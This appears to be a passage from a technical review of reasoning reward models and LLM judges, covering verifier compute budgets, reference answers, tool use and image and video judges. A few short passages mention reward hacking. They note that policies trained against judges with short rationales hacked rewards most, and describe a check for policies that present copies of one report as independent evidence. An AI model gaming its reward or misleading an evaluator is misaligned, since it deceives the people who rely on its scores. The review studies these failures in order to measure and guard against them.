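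Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between sampling solutions and verifying them. Verification can help only if at least one sampled solution is right. For the Llama verifier on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution to C^0.39. At ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

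### Combining a scalar verifier with voting

A scalar verifier leaves nearly the whole compute budget for generating solutions. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B-parameter verifier and used it to choose among solutions from a 32B reasoning model. Used alone, the verifier did worse than self-consistency, because a large pool often contains a wrong solution with a high score. With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, the verifier's top-scored solution was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency.

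The researchers then combined the scores with voting in two ways. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Pessimistic verification averages these scores and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln(N) / (number of solutions with that answer + 1).

Suppose 20 of 32 solutions give answer A and score 0.6 each, 11 give B and score 0.8 each, and one gives C and scores 0.95. Self-consistency picks A, the most common answer, and best-of-N picks C, the answer with the highest-scoring solution. Pessimistic verification lowers an answer's score more when fewer solutions support it. This reduces A to 0.52, B to 0.66 and C to 0.08, so it picks B. On AIME 2025, weighted self-consistency reached 68.8% and pessimistic verification 69.1%. On GPQA, which covers sciences outside the verifier's math training, pessimistic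 verification scored 65.6% and self-consistency 63.5%.

Montgomery and colleagues compared these methods with Heimdall, a 32B generative verifier that also used pessimistic verification. The table gives the average cost of handling 32 solutions to one AIME 2025 problem on one H100, a newer Nvidia processor.

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
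| Scalar verification, 1.5B | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| Generative verification, 32B, one rationale each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Generative verification, 32B, two rationales each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

With two rationales per solution, generative verification used about 150 times as many operations as scalar verification but took about 2,000 times as long, because most of its operations went into generating text. Much of the difference in operations comes from model size. Heimdall, the generative verifier, has about 21 times as many parameters as the scalar verifier, so with one rationale per solution, the extra text accounts for only a factor of 3.6. The experiment shows that a small scalar verifier is an efficient use of compute, but it doesn't show how a small generative verifier would compare.

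At equal budgets, the scalar verifier combined with voting beat Heimdall until the budget reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations or 22.5 minutes per problem. Its lead was 6.1% at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and 2.5% at 10¹⁶. Above the threshold, additional solutions brought little improvement and Heimdall did better. This threshold applies to two rationales per solution, Heimdall's best setting. With one rationale, Heimdall never matched the scalar verifier with voting, even with 128 solutions.

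A scalar verifier can also guide a search by scoring partial solutions. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) cut the compute for this kind of search by more than half, partly by calling the verifier less often.

### Why reasoning can still be a bargain

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reaches a much more favorable conclusion about reasoning. The table shows its RewardBench results for a 4B Qwen3 judge, with compute relative to the same judge without reasoning.

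| Section | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.47 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.87 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 1.50 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 2.45 |

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the compute. The paper gives a range of 1.3 to 2.9 times across three model sizes, but its results include a figure of 4.28 times for the 0.6B model on the Reasoning section. That model also scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so extra compute can be wasted on a very weak judge.

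Other ways of using more compute improved the 4B judge less than reasoning did, except on safety. Sampling three verdicts without reasoning tripled the compute and added 0.9 points. Including seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points for about 8 times the compute. The examples may still take less time than reasoning, despite requiring more operations, because the judge only has to read them, while it has to write its reasoning. On safety, a written rubric raised accuracy to 95.3% for 1.26 times the compute, a larger gain than reasoning achieved and with less compute.

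This result is compatible with those of Singhi and Montgomery and their colleagues, because the studies compare different uses of the compute budget. In the formula C = S × (1 + λV), one verification as long as the solution gives C = 2S, which also doubles the compute, so the studies roughly agree on how much compute one rationale takes. But Singhi and colleagues could use that compute to generate more solutions instead, and their largest figures come from sampling up to 32 rationales for each solution. The Qwen3 judges only had to pick the better of two finished responses, so generating more responses was not an option.

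Self-consistency also works only when a program can check whether two answers match. Two essays or pieces of advice almost never do, so a vote cannot replace a judge of open-ended responses. For such tasks, the relevant alternative is a scalar model large enough to use the same compute, which none of these three studies tested.

### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without a rationale. CAMEL, the 14B judge that Zhu and colleagues built, first gives a one-token verdict, A or B, and measures its confidence as

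confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|.

The judge stops after its first verdict if its confidence is at least 5, which means one verdict is about 148 times as probable as the other. Otherwise, it writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. During training, every pair appeared twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, to teach the judge to overturn its mistakes.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* uses a similar design but adds a second measure of confidence, based on how much probability goes to tokens other than A and B. Its judge reasons only when both measures are low. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

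| Judge | Never reasons | Reasons when unsure | Always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, 14B | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | 77.6 | 84.3 | 84.2 |

The 82.9% accuracy in CAMEL's abstract is the score of the version that always reflects. Reflecting only when unsure lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. Training with forced first verdicts seems to matter little, because a judge trained without them, on the same number of samples per pair, scored 82.7% when it always reflected.

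The Fast-Slow judge lost no accuracy, but its savings were modest. It generated 22.5% fewer tokens on average and took 27.1% less time when judging one pair at a time. The token reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench (the easiest benchmark), 22.3% on RM-Bench, and only 6.2% on JudgeBench (the hardest), where judges most need to reason.

The judge's confidence was a fairly reliable guide to when it could skip reasoning. The 8B judge gave an immediate final verdict on 5,687 of 14,632 pairs and was wrong on 214 of those. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the errors. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the first verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a right verdict with a wrong one in 18.1%.

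*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* calculates that a perfect rule for choosing between the two verdicts would reach 90.3% on JudgeBench, and suggests that better routing could bring large gains. That suggestion is probably too optimistic, because two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would also have at least one right verdict about 90% of the time. Some of those right verdicts would be lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence could identify.

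*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between samples, instead of token probabilities, to decide when to reason at length. The model writes five short answers and stops if at least four agree. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of the problems needed no long reasoning. The paper's text reports savings of 62% in time and 49% in operations, but its results table implies 39% (from 3.6 to 2.2 seconds) and 34% (from 23.7 to 15.7 trillion operations). Accuracy was 78.4% with this rule and 75.2% when the model always reasoned at length.

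### Shortening the rationale

Another way to save compute is to shorten the reasoning that the judge does write, but this can lower accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports such a drop for a 4B model trained to make decisions, which is not strictly a reward model. The model normally wrote about 2,100 tokens of reasoning and chose correctly on 60.4% of a set of difficult pairs. A budget of 512 tokens cut the length roughly in half but lowered accuracy to 52.9%. Short reasoning may also worsen reward hacking, which benchmarks miss. Among the policies that Liu and colleagues trained, those trained against judges with short rationales showed the worst reward hacking.

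*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the rationale instead of cutting it short. Its judge, LatentGRM, reasons in fewer, latent steps, which are lists of numbers rather than words. When LatentGRM and an ordinary 8B judge each had to produce exactly 50 steps, their running times differed by less than 2%. A latent step is therefore no faster than writing a word, and LatentGRM saves time only by taking fewer steps. People cannot read the latent reasoning directly, and the reported running times exclude the separate process of translating it into text.

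### Running a judge while a policy trains

Nvidia's recipes show how quickly a judge's work grows during reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Its judge is a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them used per token. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) builds its judge on the same base model and compares every pair of responses to each prompt. With *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s prompt and response counts, this would take 128 × 120 = 15,360 judgments per step, while the policy writes only 2,048 responses. If each judgment included a 1,000-token rationale, generating the rationales would take 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per step.

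A pointwise judge avoids most of these comparisons. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one from ordinary preference pairs. During training, the judge scores the chosen and rejected responses several times each, and a judgment of the chosen response earns a reward if its score is higher than the rejected response's average. Judging eight responses then takes eight calls, while RRM needs 32 if it compares each response with four others.

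Judging took 210 seconds per training step with the pointwise judge, compared with 560 seconds with RM-R1, a pairwise judge. The pointwise judge took 22 more hours to train but saved 61 hours of policy training, a net saving of 39 hours. At 350 seconds saved per step, it takes about 226 steps to make up for the extra training time, so a pairwise judge may still take less time overall for a short run. A scalar model was faster than both judges.

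The pointwise judge was nearly as accurate as the pairwise one. When Song and colleagues trained three 32B judges on the same data, the pointwise judge averaged 77.1 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the pairwise judge 77.7, and a scalar model 71.6. Some of the time saved by judging pointwise can be used for voting. Across four benchmarks, the 32B pointwise judge averaged 77.2 with one judgment, 79.6 with two and 81.4 with eight. The second judgment accounted for more than half of the gain, mainly by breaking ties, which fell from 8.2% to 2.3% of pairs.

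A policy trained against the pointwise judge scored 54.0% on part of MMLU-Pro, up from 47.9% before training and higher than policies trained against RRM or a 27B scalar model. When the judge used four votes per response, which matched the compute budget of the pairwise judges, the policy scored 56.6%, higher than one trained against RM-R1. More compute does not always help this much. *RRC* (2026), which converts a judge's preferences into rankings before using them as rewards, found that giving a competing method more judging compute was not enough to match the benefit of the rankings.

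Better scheduling can hide some of the cost. *Think Before You Score* (2026) runs the judge on a separate server, which starts scoring finished responses while the policy is still writing others. If a training step has K batches, the time saved is

(K − 1) × the shorter of the writing time and the judging time per batch.

If ten batches each take 20 seconds to write and 20 seconds to judge, judging each batch while the next is being written cuts the step from 400 seconds to 220. If judging takes 60 seconds per batch, the overlap still saves 180 seconds, but the step takes 620 seconds and the policy's processors are idle for most of it. The server also stores the processed form of the instructions shared by every judgment, so it doesn't have to process them again each time.

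These methods reduce the waiting time, but the judge still needs its own hardware, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges used as much as the policy did. A developer who can't afford that hardware can distill the judge into a scalar model, which has to score the policy's new responses without reasoning about them.

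## Giving the judge reference answers and tools

A longer rationale can't supply a fact that the judge lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge given only this reply found no error in three runs. When the researchers also gave it the passages, it found that the first one gives a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

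A judge that cannot solve a problem or count reliably may write a fluent rationale for the wrong verdict. During judging, developers can show it a reference answer or let it run code or search for evidence. GenRM-CoT's developers, by contrast, used reference solutions only to write training rationales.

### Why exact matching fails

The least compute-intensive way to use a reference answer is to have a program check whether the response's final answer matches it. On math, such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but according to *Checking the Checkers* they reject 7 to 14% of right ones, often because of notation or formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of right answers. Acceptance rates also vary with the checker's settings, from 54% to 95% across four configurations of common math checkers on the same set of equivalent answers.

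Longer reference answers make matching harder. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used school math questions whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH. They found that only 60% of math problems, and 45% of exam questions across many subjects, have a single numerical answer that a program can check.

A language model can make the comparison instead. It receives the question, the last step of the response and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging the response without a reference, because the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

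Language models tend to make the opposite error from programs. On 500 MATH problems, *Checking the Checkers* reports that a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The review combines the two error rates in one number:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

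If the errors are random, the learning signal in GRPO is proportional to J, which is 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the language model, so the program is the better choice for these problems. On science questions, the program may reject more than half of the right answers, and its J can fall below 0.5. The formula also somewhat overstates the value of language models as judges, because at equal J, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones.

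### The judge's confidence as a reward

Su and colleagues' verifier writes no rationale. It outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch, and the reward is either this verdict or the judge's confidence:

reward = P(1) if the verdict is 1, or 1 − P(0) if the verdict is 0.

P(0) and P(1) add up to nearly 1, so both cases give roughly the probability of a match. A doubtful match with a probability of 0.7 earns 0.7 instead of 1.

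To build the verifier, the researchers trained a 7B model on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. The responses it judged came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, so they varied in quality and format. The researchers then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the policies' accuracy. The math column is for the first algorithm, REINFORCE, and the other columns cover college exam questions in at least 48 subjects.

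| Source of the reward | Math | Exams, REINFORCE | Exams, REINFORCE++ | Exams, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 57.2 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 7B verifier, verdict | 62.5 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| 7B verifier, confidence | 62.2 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, verdict | 62.7 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, confidence | 62.3 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |

The language-model judges beat the program in every column, and the 7B verifier did about as well as its teacher. Rewarding confidence helped on the exams with two of the three algorithms. With REINFORCE and the 7B verifier, it added 3.7 points in both STEM and the social sciences, 4.8 in applied sciences and 7.2 in the humanities. It made no real difference in math, where Su and colleagues think the judge was nearly certain anyway.

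The gap widened with more training data. When the researchers increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, exam accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the program and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier's verdicts.

However, Qwen2.5-72B both supplied the verdicts used to train the verifier and graded the trained policies, so a policy that exploited Qwen's errors would score higher than it should. Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which is some reassurance, but both models could make the same errors.

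### How accurate these verifiers are

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that see a reference answer. It has 1,000 questions whose answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short text, and each question comes with one right and one wrong response. A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, uses responses on which five strong language models split three to two. Human annotators labeled both sets.

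| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, no reference | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 67.0 | – | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 75.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | – | 87.9 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier, 7B | 94.0 | – | 72.2 |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 91.8 | – | 85.9 |

The scores on the hard set need careful interpretation. Of its 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9, the same as Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B was also one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set, which lowers its score. Training a verifier for the task can still help a lot: CompassVerifier scored 85.9. Many of the judges' mistakes were simple, such as rejecting a correct response because it listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

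Yan and colleagues then used five of the verifiers to train a 3B policy. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes the outcome as a rough threshold: verifiers with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. The review also cites a case in which the verifier xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

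### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A judge that relies on a reference repeats the reference's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that replaced correct reference answers to math problems with mistakes the policy typically makes. The policy lost an average of 1.5 points across five benchmarks when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points when all were wrong. A correction for noisy rewards failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references fixed the problem.

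Incomplete references are a more common problem for open-ended questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based verdicts with human ones on 624 answers. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference did not list every right answer. On 26 answers that people considered correct but the reference-based labels marked as wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The paper advises trusting a match and looking for independent facts when the reference doesn't settle the question.

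In some tasks, a single correct reference can mislead the judge. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in news summaries, with or without the original article. The article made the judges' complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article can have many good summaries, so a summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. A reference did help on questions with one right answer.

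Judges don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and changed the candidate answers to match. Judges often disregarded a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training, and prompting did not fix this. Such a judge may catch a wrong reference, but it will also reject a correct one when its own knowledge is out of date.

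### Themis, the first reward model with tools

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, gave a reward model access to seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a weather service and Google search. Their model, Themis (unrelated to the 2026 study of code judges with the same name), judges one response in five stages:

1. It decides whether it needs a tool.
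2. It writes the call to the tool.
3. It receives the result.
4. It writes a rationale based on what it has gathered.
5. A scalar head computes the score.

Themis is a hybrid reward model with tools. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls, rationales and incorrect answers for its 13,604 training examples. On a test set built the same way, Themis picked the right answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a scalar model trained from the same 7B base. The gain depended heavily on the tool. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation and from 83.5% to 100% on weather, but only from 92.6% to 93.3% with Wikipedia, and it fell from 72.4% to 64.9% with Google search. The researchers chose most of these questions because a tool could answer them, so the average is weak evidence of how well Themis would handle ordinary requests.

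When Li and colleagues stopped training Themis to write the rationale, its accuracy fell to 89.3%. Most of its lead over the scalar model therefore came from the tool calls and their results. The rationale mattered most on questions that required several tools, where accuracy fell from 99.3% to 68.7% without it.

They also tested whether the score depended on the tool's output. For a question about the weather in New York, they changed the result from sunny to raining, which made the originally correct answer wrong. Accuracy on such cases, measured against the new labels, was only slightly lower, so the scores did depend on the output.

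### Learning to run code while judging

The judge in Xu, Chen and colleagues' *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns for itself when to write code. The judge, called TIR-Judge, reasons for a while, writes a short Python program, reads the output and continues, with at most three programs per judgment. Its reward is

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean),

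where "correct" is 1 for a right verdict and 0 otherwise, and "clean" is 1 only if the code ran without errors, stayed within the limit and the output had the required format. A right verdict after a program that crashed earns 0.1. For safety and general chat requests, the judge gets full credit only if it uses no code at all, which discourages pointless programs. Training also skips the tokens in the programs' output, so that the judge doesn't learn to write results instead of computing them.

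Xu and colleagues used 26,000 preference pairs. One version of the judge first imitated about 10,000 judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher:

1. The starting model practices with reinforcement learning.
2. It writes four judgments for each prompt, and the researchers keep one that is correct and error-free, preferring short ones with few programs.
3. The original starting model learns to imitate the kept judgments.
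4. It practices with reinforcement learning again, and the cycle repeats.

An example from the TIR-Judge paper shows what code adds. A user asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. Both responses have enough Os, but the second contains some lowercase words. Qwen3-8B, judging without code, counted line by line. It counted an O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and arrived at totals of 23 and 20. It concluded that both letters failed, then preferred the second for having more Os, contradicting its own count. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python that counted the Os and compared each response with an all-capitals copy of itself. The program counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and detected the lowercase letters in the second, so the judge correctly chose the first.

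The table gives pairwise accuracy on the five parts of PPE Correctness. RRM reasons without running code.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Programming | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with code | 72.0 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | 76.6 | 94.0 | 58.5 | 68.8 | 80.8 | 75.7 |
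| RRM, 32B | 80.5 | 94.3 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 75.3 |

Access to code hardly helped an untrained judge. After training, the 8B TIR-Judge matched the average score of RRM, a judge four times its size, but only because it led by 20 points on precise instructions. RRM scored higher on the other four parts of the benchmark. On GPQA's science questions, TIR-Judge barely improved on Qwen3-8B, since code can't supply missing knowledge.

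Some of the improvement over Qwen3-8B comes from training rather than from running code. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without letting it run code. The judge that could run code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instructions but slightly worse on chat and safety. It was also no slower than other reasoning judges, because training had favored short judgments.

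### Judges that search for evidence

A judge that can compute but not look things up is weak on facts. On RewardBench 2, the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero beat Claude Opus 4 on math by 84.1 to 74.9 but lost on factuality by 64.8 to 82.7. *OpenReward* (2025) has its judge alternate between reasoning and searching, using the preprint archive arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones, before it picks one of two responses.

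A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the search returns. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

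A reward model can also judge how well a response uses evidence that a search has already found. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains a 4B judge for this and uses it to train a policy without reference answers. The documents stay fixed, and the policy writes only the final answer. The judge assigns the answer a label y from 1 to 7, and the reward is (y − 1) / 6.

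This design includes a check for reward hacking. If all the documents trace back to one source, an honest answer can earn at most a 3, or a reward of 0.33. A higher score means that either the judge made a mistake or the policy has learned to present copies of one report as independent confirmation.

### Judging an agent's actions

An AI agent may search, open web pages and run code many times before it answers. A reward based only on the final answer treats an agent that failed at the last step the same as one that never made progress. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-RRM, an 8B judge trained to read the whole sequence of actions. It writes its reasoning, then a short critique of the mistakes, then a score from 0 to 1. It has no reference answer, and its training began with judgments by gpt-oss-120b.

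The researchers used the critique and the score to improve an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The agent can revise its work after reading the critique, with no training at all. In training, the score can supplement the reward for a right answer:

reward = correctness + 0.3 × score.

The fullest version trains the agent on both its first attempts and its revisions. The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions that require search or other tools.

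| Agent | GAIA (text only) | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 |
| Untrained, revises after a critique | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| Trained on correctness only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Trained on correctness and score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Trained with score and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The score added 9 points on xbench but only 2.9 on GAIA, or three questions out of 103. Adding critiques raised GAIA by another 6.8 points, though this version was also trained on twice as many attempts per question. Giving the score more weight helped only up to a point, and performance declined slightly at a weight of 0.5. Fan and colleagues did not compare Agent-RRM with a scalar model trained on the same scores, so the experiment shows that judging the process can help but not that the judge has to reason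 in writing.

### Reasoning or added information?

Yan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between giving a judge the reference answer and having it reason. Showing Qwen3-8B the reference raised its accuracy by 18 points. With the reference, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.2 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, scored 94.8. On the hard set, R1 scored 86.6 and V3 scored 79.7. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but it is plausible that most comparisons are easy once a judge has the answer, and that reasoning helps with the disputed ones. This also fits the success of Su and colleagues' verifier, which writes no reasoning.

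Source documents also matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves unflagged. Guessing would be expected to score 0.5, and the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

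A reference can help even when it comes from the judge itself and adds no outside information. In Zheng and colleagues' early test on math, GPT-4 judged more reliably when its reference was an answer it had written before seeing the ones it was judging. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that judges using their own answer as a reference became much better at rejecting wrong answers when their own was right, but less accurate when it was wrong, because they marked down responses that disagreed with it.

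## Reward models that reason about images and video

A model that judges images has to detect a defect before it can reason about it. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photo of a small train in a park, where one response says the train has six cars and another says four. The judge can't tell which is right from the wording, so it has to count the cars. If it miscounts, it can write a careful rationale for the wrong verdict, and a reader who sees only the rationale will not notice.

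These judges are vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and process them together with text. They can assess text about an image, such as a caption, by checking it against the image, and most claims in the text are either true or false. They can also assess an image or video that a model generated from a prompt. This requires judging whether the requested objects are there and whether the result looks good, which is partly a matter of taste.

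### Judging text about images

LLaVA-Critic was the first open model built as a general judge of text about images. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, on 113,000 judgments covering 46,000 images. About 73,000 of the judgments score a single response and 40,000 compare two. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for the judgments. For the comparisons, it explained preferences that people or an earlier GPT model had supplied.

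In these comparisons, LLaVA-Critic gives its preference before its reason. The explanation therefore cannot affect the choice, so LLaVA-Critic acts as a verdict-only judge. When it scores a single response, the prompt determines whether the score or the reasons come first. In the train example, the reasons come first and the score of 85 comes last. One reason is that the caption should have called the train stationary instead of traveling, a distinction that a still photo can rarely show.

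Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a judge that always reasons before giving a verdict. They had GPT-4o write a rationale for each of 200,000 preference pairs, with up to three attempts to reach the labeled verdict, and trained a 7B Qwen2.5-VL model to imitate the results. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the pairs GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly on its first attempt.

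Their first reinforcement learning runs collapsed into garbled text. They used Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that standardizes advantages across a whole batch. Like GRPO, it limits ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, but the limit may not apply when the advantage is negative. If a token's probability has risen from 0.00005 to 0.90 and its advantage is −1, the token contributes about −20,000 to the objective. Standardizing can also produce extreme advantages. In a batch with 255 correct judgments and one incorrect one, the incorrect judgment gets an advantage of about −16.

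Zhang and colleagues' modified algorithm, StableReinforce, keeps ρ between 0.001 and 1,000 and sets any advantage beyond 3 or −3 to zero. Without the limit on ρ, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 test items about images, fell from 71.9% to 67.4%. Without the limit on advantages, it fell to 69.0%. The limit on advantages has a side effect. If right judgments earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, then

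advantage of a wrong judgment = −√((1 − share wrong) / share wrong).

This falls below −3 once fewer than 10% of the judgments are wrong, so a judge that rarely errs no longer learns directly from its errors. The 10% cutoff is approximate for R1-Reward because its reward has more than two levels.

The extra levels address a different problem. The judge sometimes argued that response 2 was better and then chose response 1. Zhang and colleagues had another vision-language model check each rationale against its verdict, and used the reward

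reward = right × (1 + 0.5 × consistent) + 0.5 × correctly formatted.

When the output is correctly formatted, a correct verdict receives a reward of 2 if it follows from the rationale and 1.5 if it contradicts the rationale, while a wrong verdict receives 0.5. This discourages contradictions, but a rationale that describes an object that isn't in the image can still receive the full reward if the verdict is correct and follows from it.

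The same study trained other kinds of judge from the same model on the same 200,000 pairs. On VL-RewardBench, a scalar model scored 56.4%, a hybrid that critiques each response before scoring it scored 60.8%, and a judge trained only by imitation scored 64.8%. R1-Reward scored 71.9%, or 76.5% with 15 votes. Zhang and colleagues think the imitation-only judge beat the scalar and hybrid models mainly because it sees both responses together. They did not train a judge that sees both responses but gives only a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much of R1-Reward's lead comes from reasoning.

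### Judging generated images and video

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Their 7B judge, UnifiedReward-Think, assesses generated images and video as well as text about them. They started from UnifiedReward, an existing judge that gives at most a brief justification, and trained it in three steps:

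1. The judge imitates GPT-4o's rationales for 5,000 pairs of generated images.
2. It writes rationales for about 100,000 pairs of all kinds and learns from those that led to a right verdict.
3. It practices with GRPO on the pairs it got wrong.

For generated images and video, the judge rates both candidates out of ten on several qualities and adds up the ratings. In one example, the prompt describes a blonde woman in a green blouse turning on a faucet. The judge noted that the woman in the first video had dark hair and that no water was visible. It gave that video 15 points out of 30 and the second video 27.

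The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench for text about images, and on GenAI-Bench, without tied pairs, for generated images and video.

| Judge | Text about images | Generated images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Trained further without reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, with a rationale | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 |

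Once the judge had learned to reason, writing a rationale added only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the training and remained when the judge answered directly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned to reason implicitly. Extra training may also explain some of the gain, because the version without reasoning skipped the two training stages before GRPO.

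### A video judge that looks again

Video is harder to judge because the judge model usually receives only a few frames and can miss important details. It then reasons in text without returning to the video, which *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues makes it more likely to forget or invent details. The paper's 7B judge starts with a few evenly spaced frames, writes a provisional verdict and its confidence, and then either requests specific additional frames or gives its final verdict.

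Each frame takes up about 500 tokens, so the judge cannot keep every frame it requests. VR-Thinker drops older frames after a fixed number of rounds and keeps a short written summary of them. The space needed for images is roughly

tokens = (initial frames + rounds remembered × frames per request) × tokens per frame.

With eight initial frames, four per request and two rounds retained, this comes to (8 + 2 × 4) × 500 = 8,000 tokens, however many requests the judge makes. But if a summary misdescribes a frame, the judge will keep reasoning from the mistake unless it requests the frame again.

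VR-Thinker's training follows nearly the same three steps as UnifiedReward-Think's, but its labels cover separate qualities of each video as well as the overall preference. Its reward for accuracy is

reward = α × overall verdict right + (1 − α) × share of separate verdicts right,

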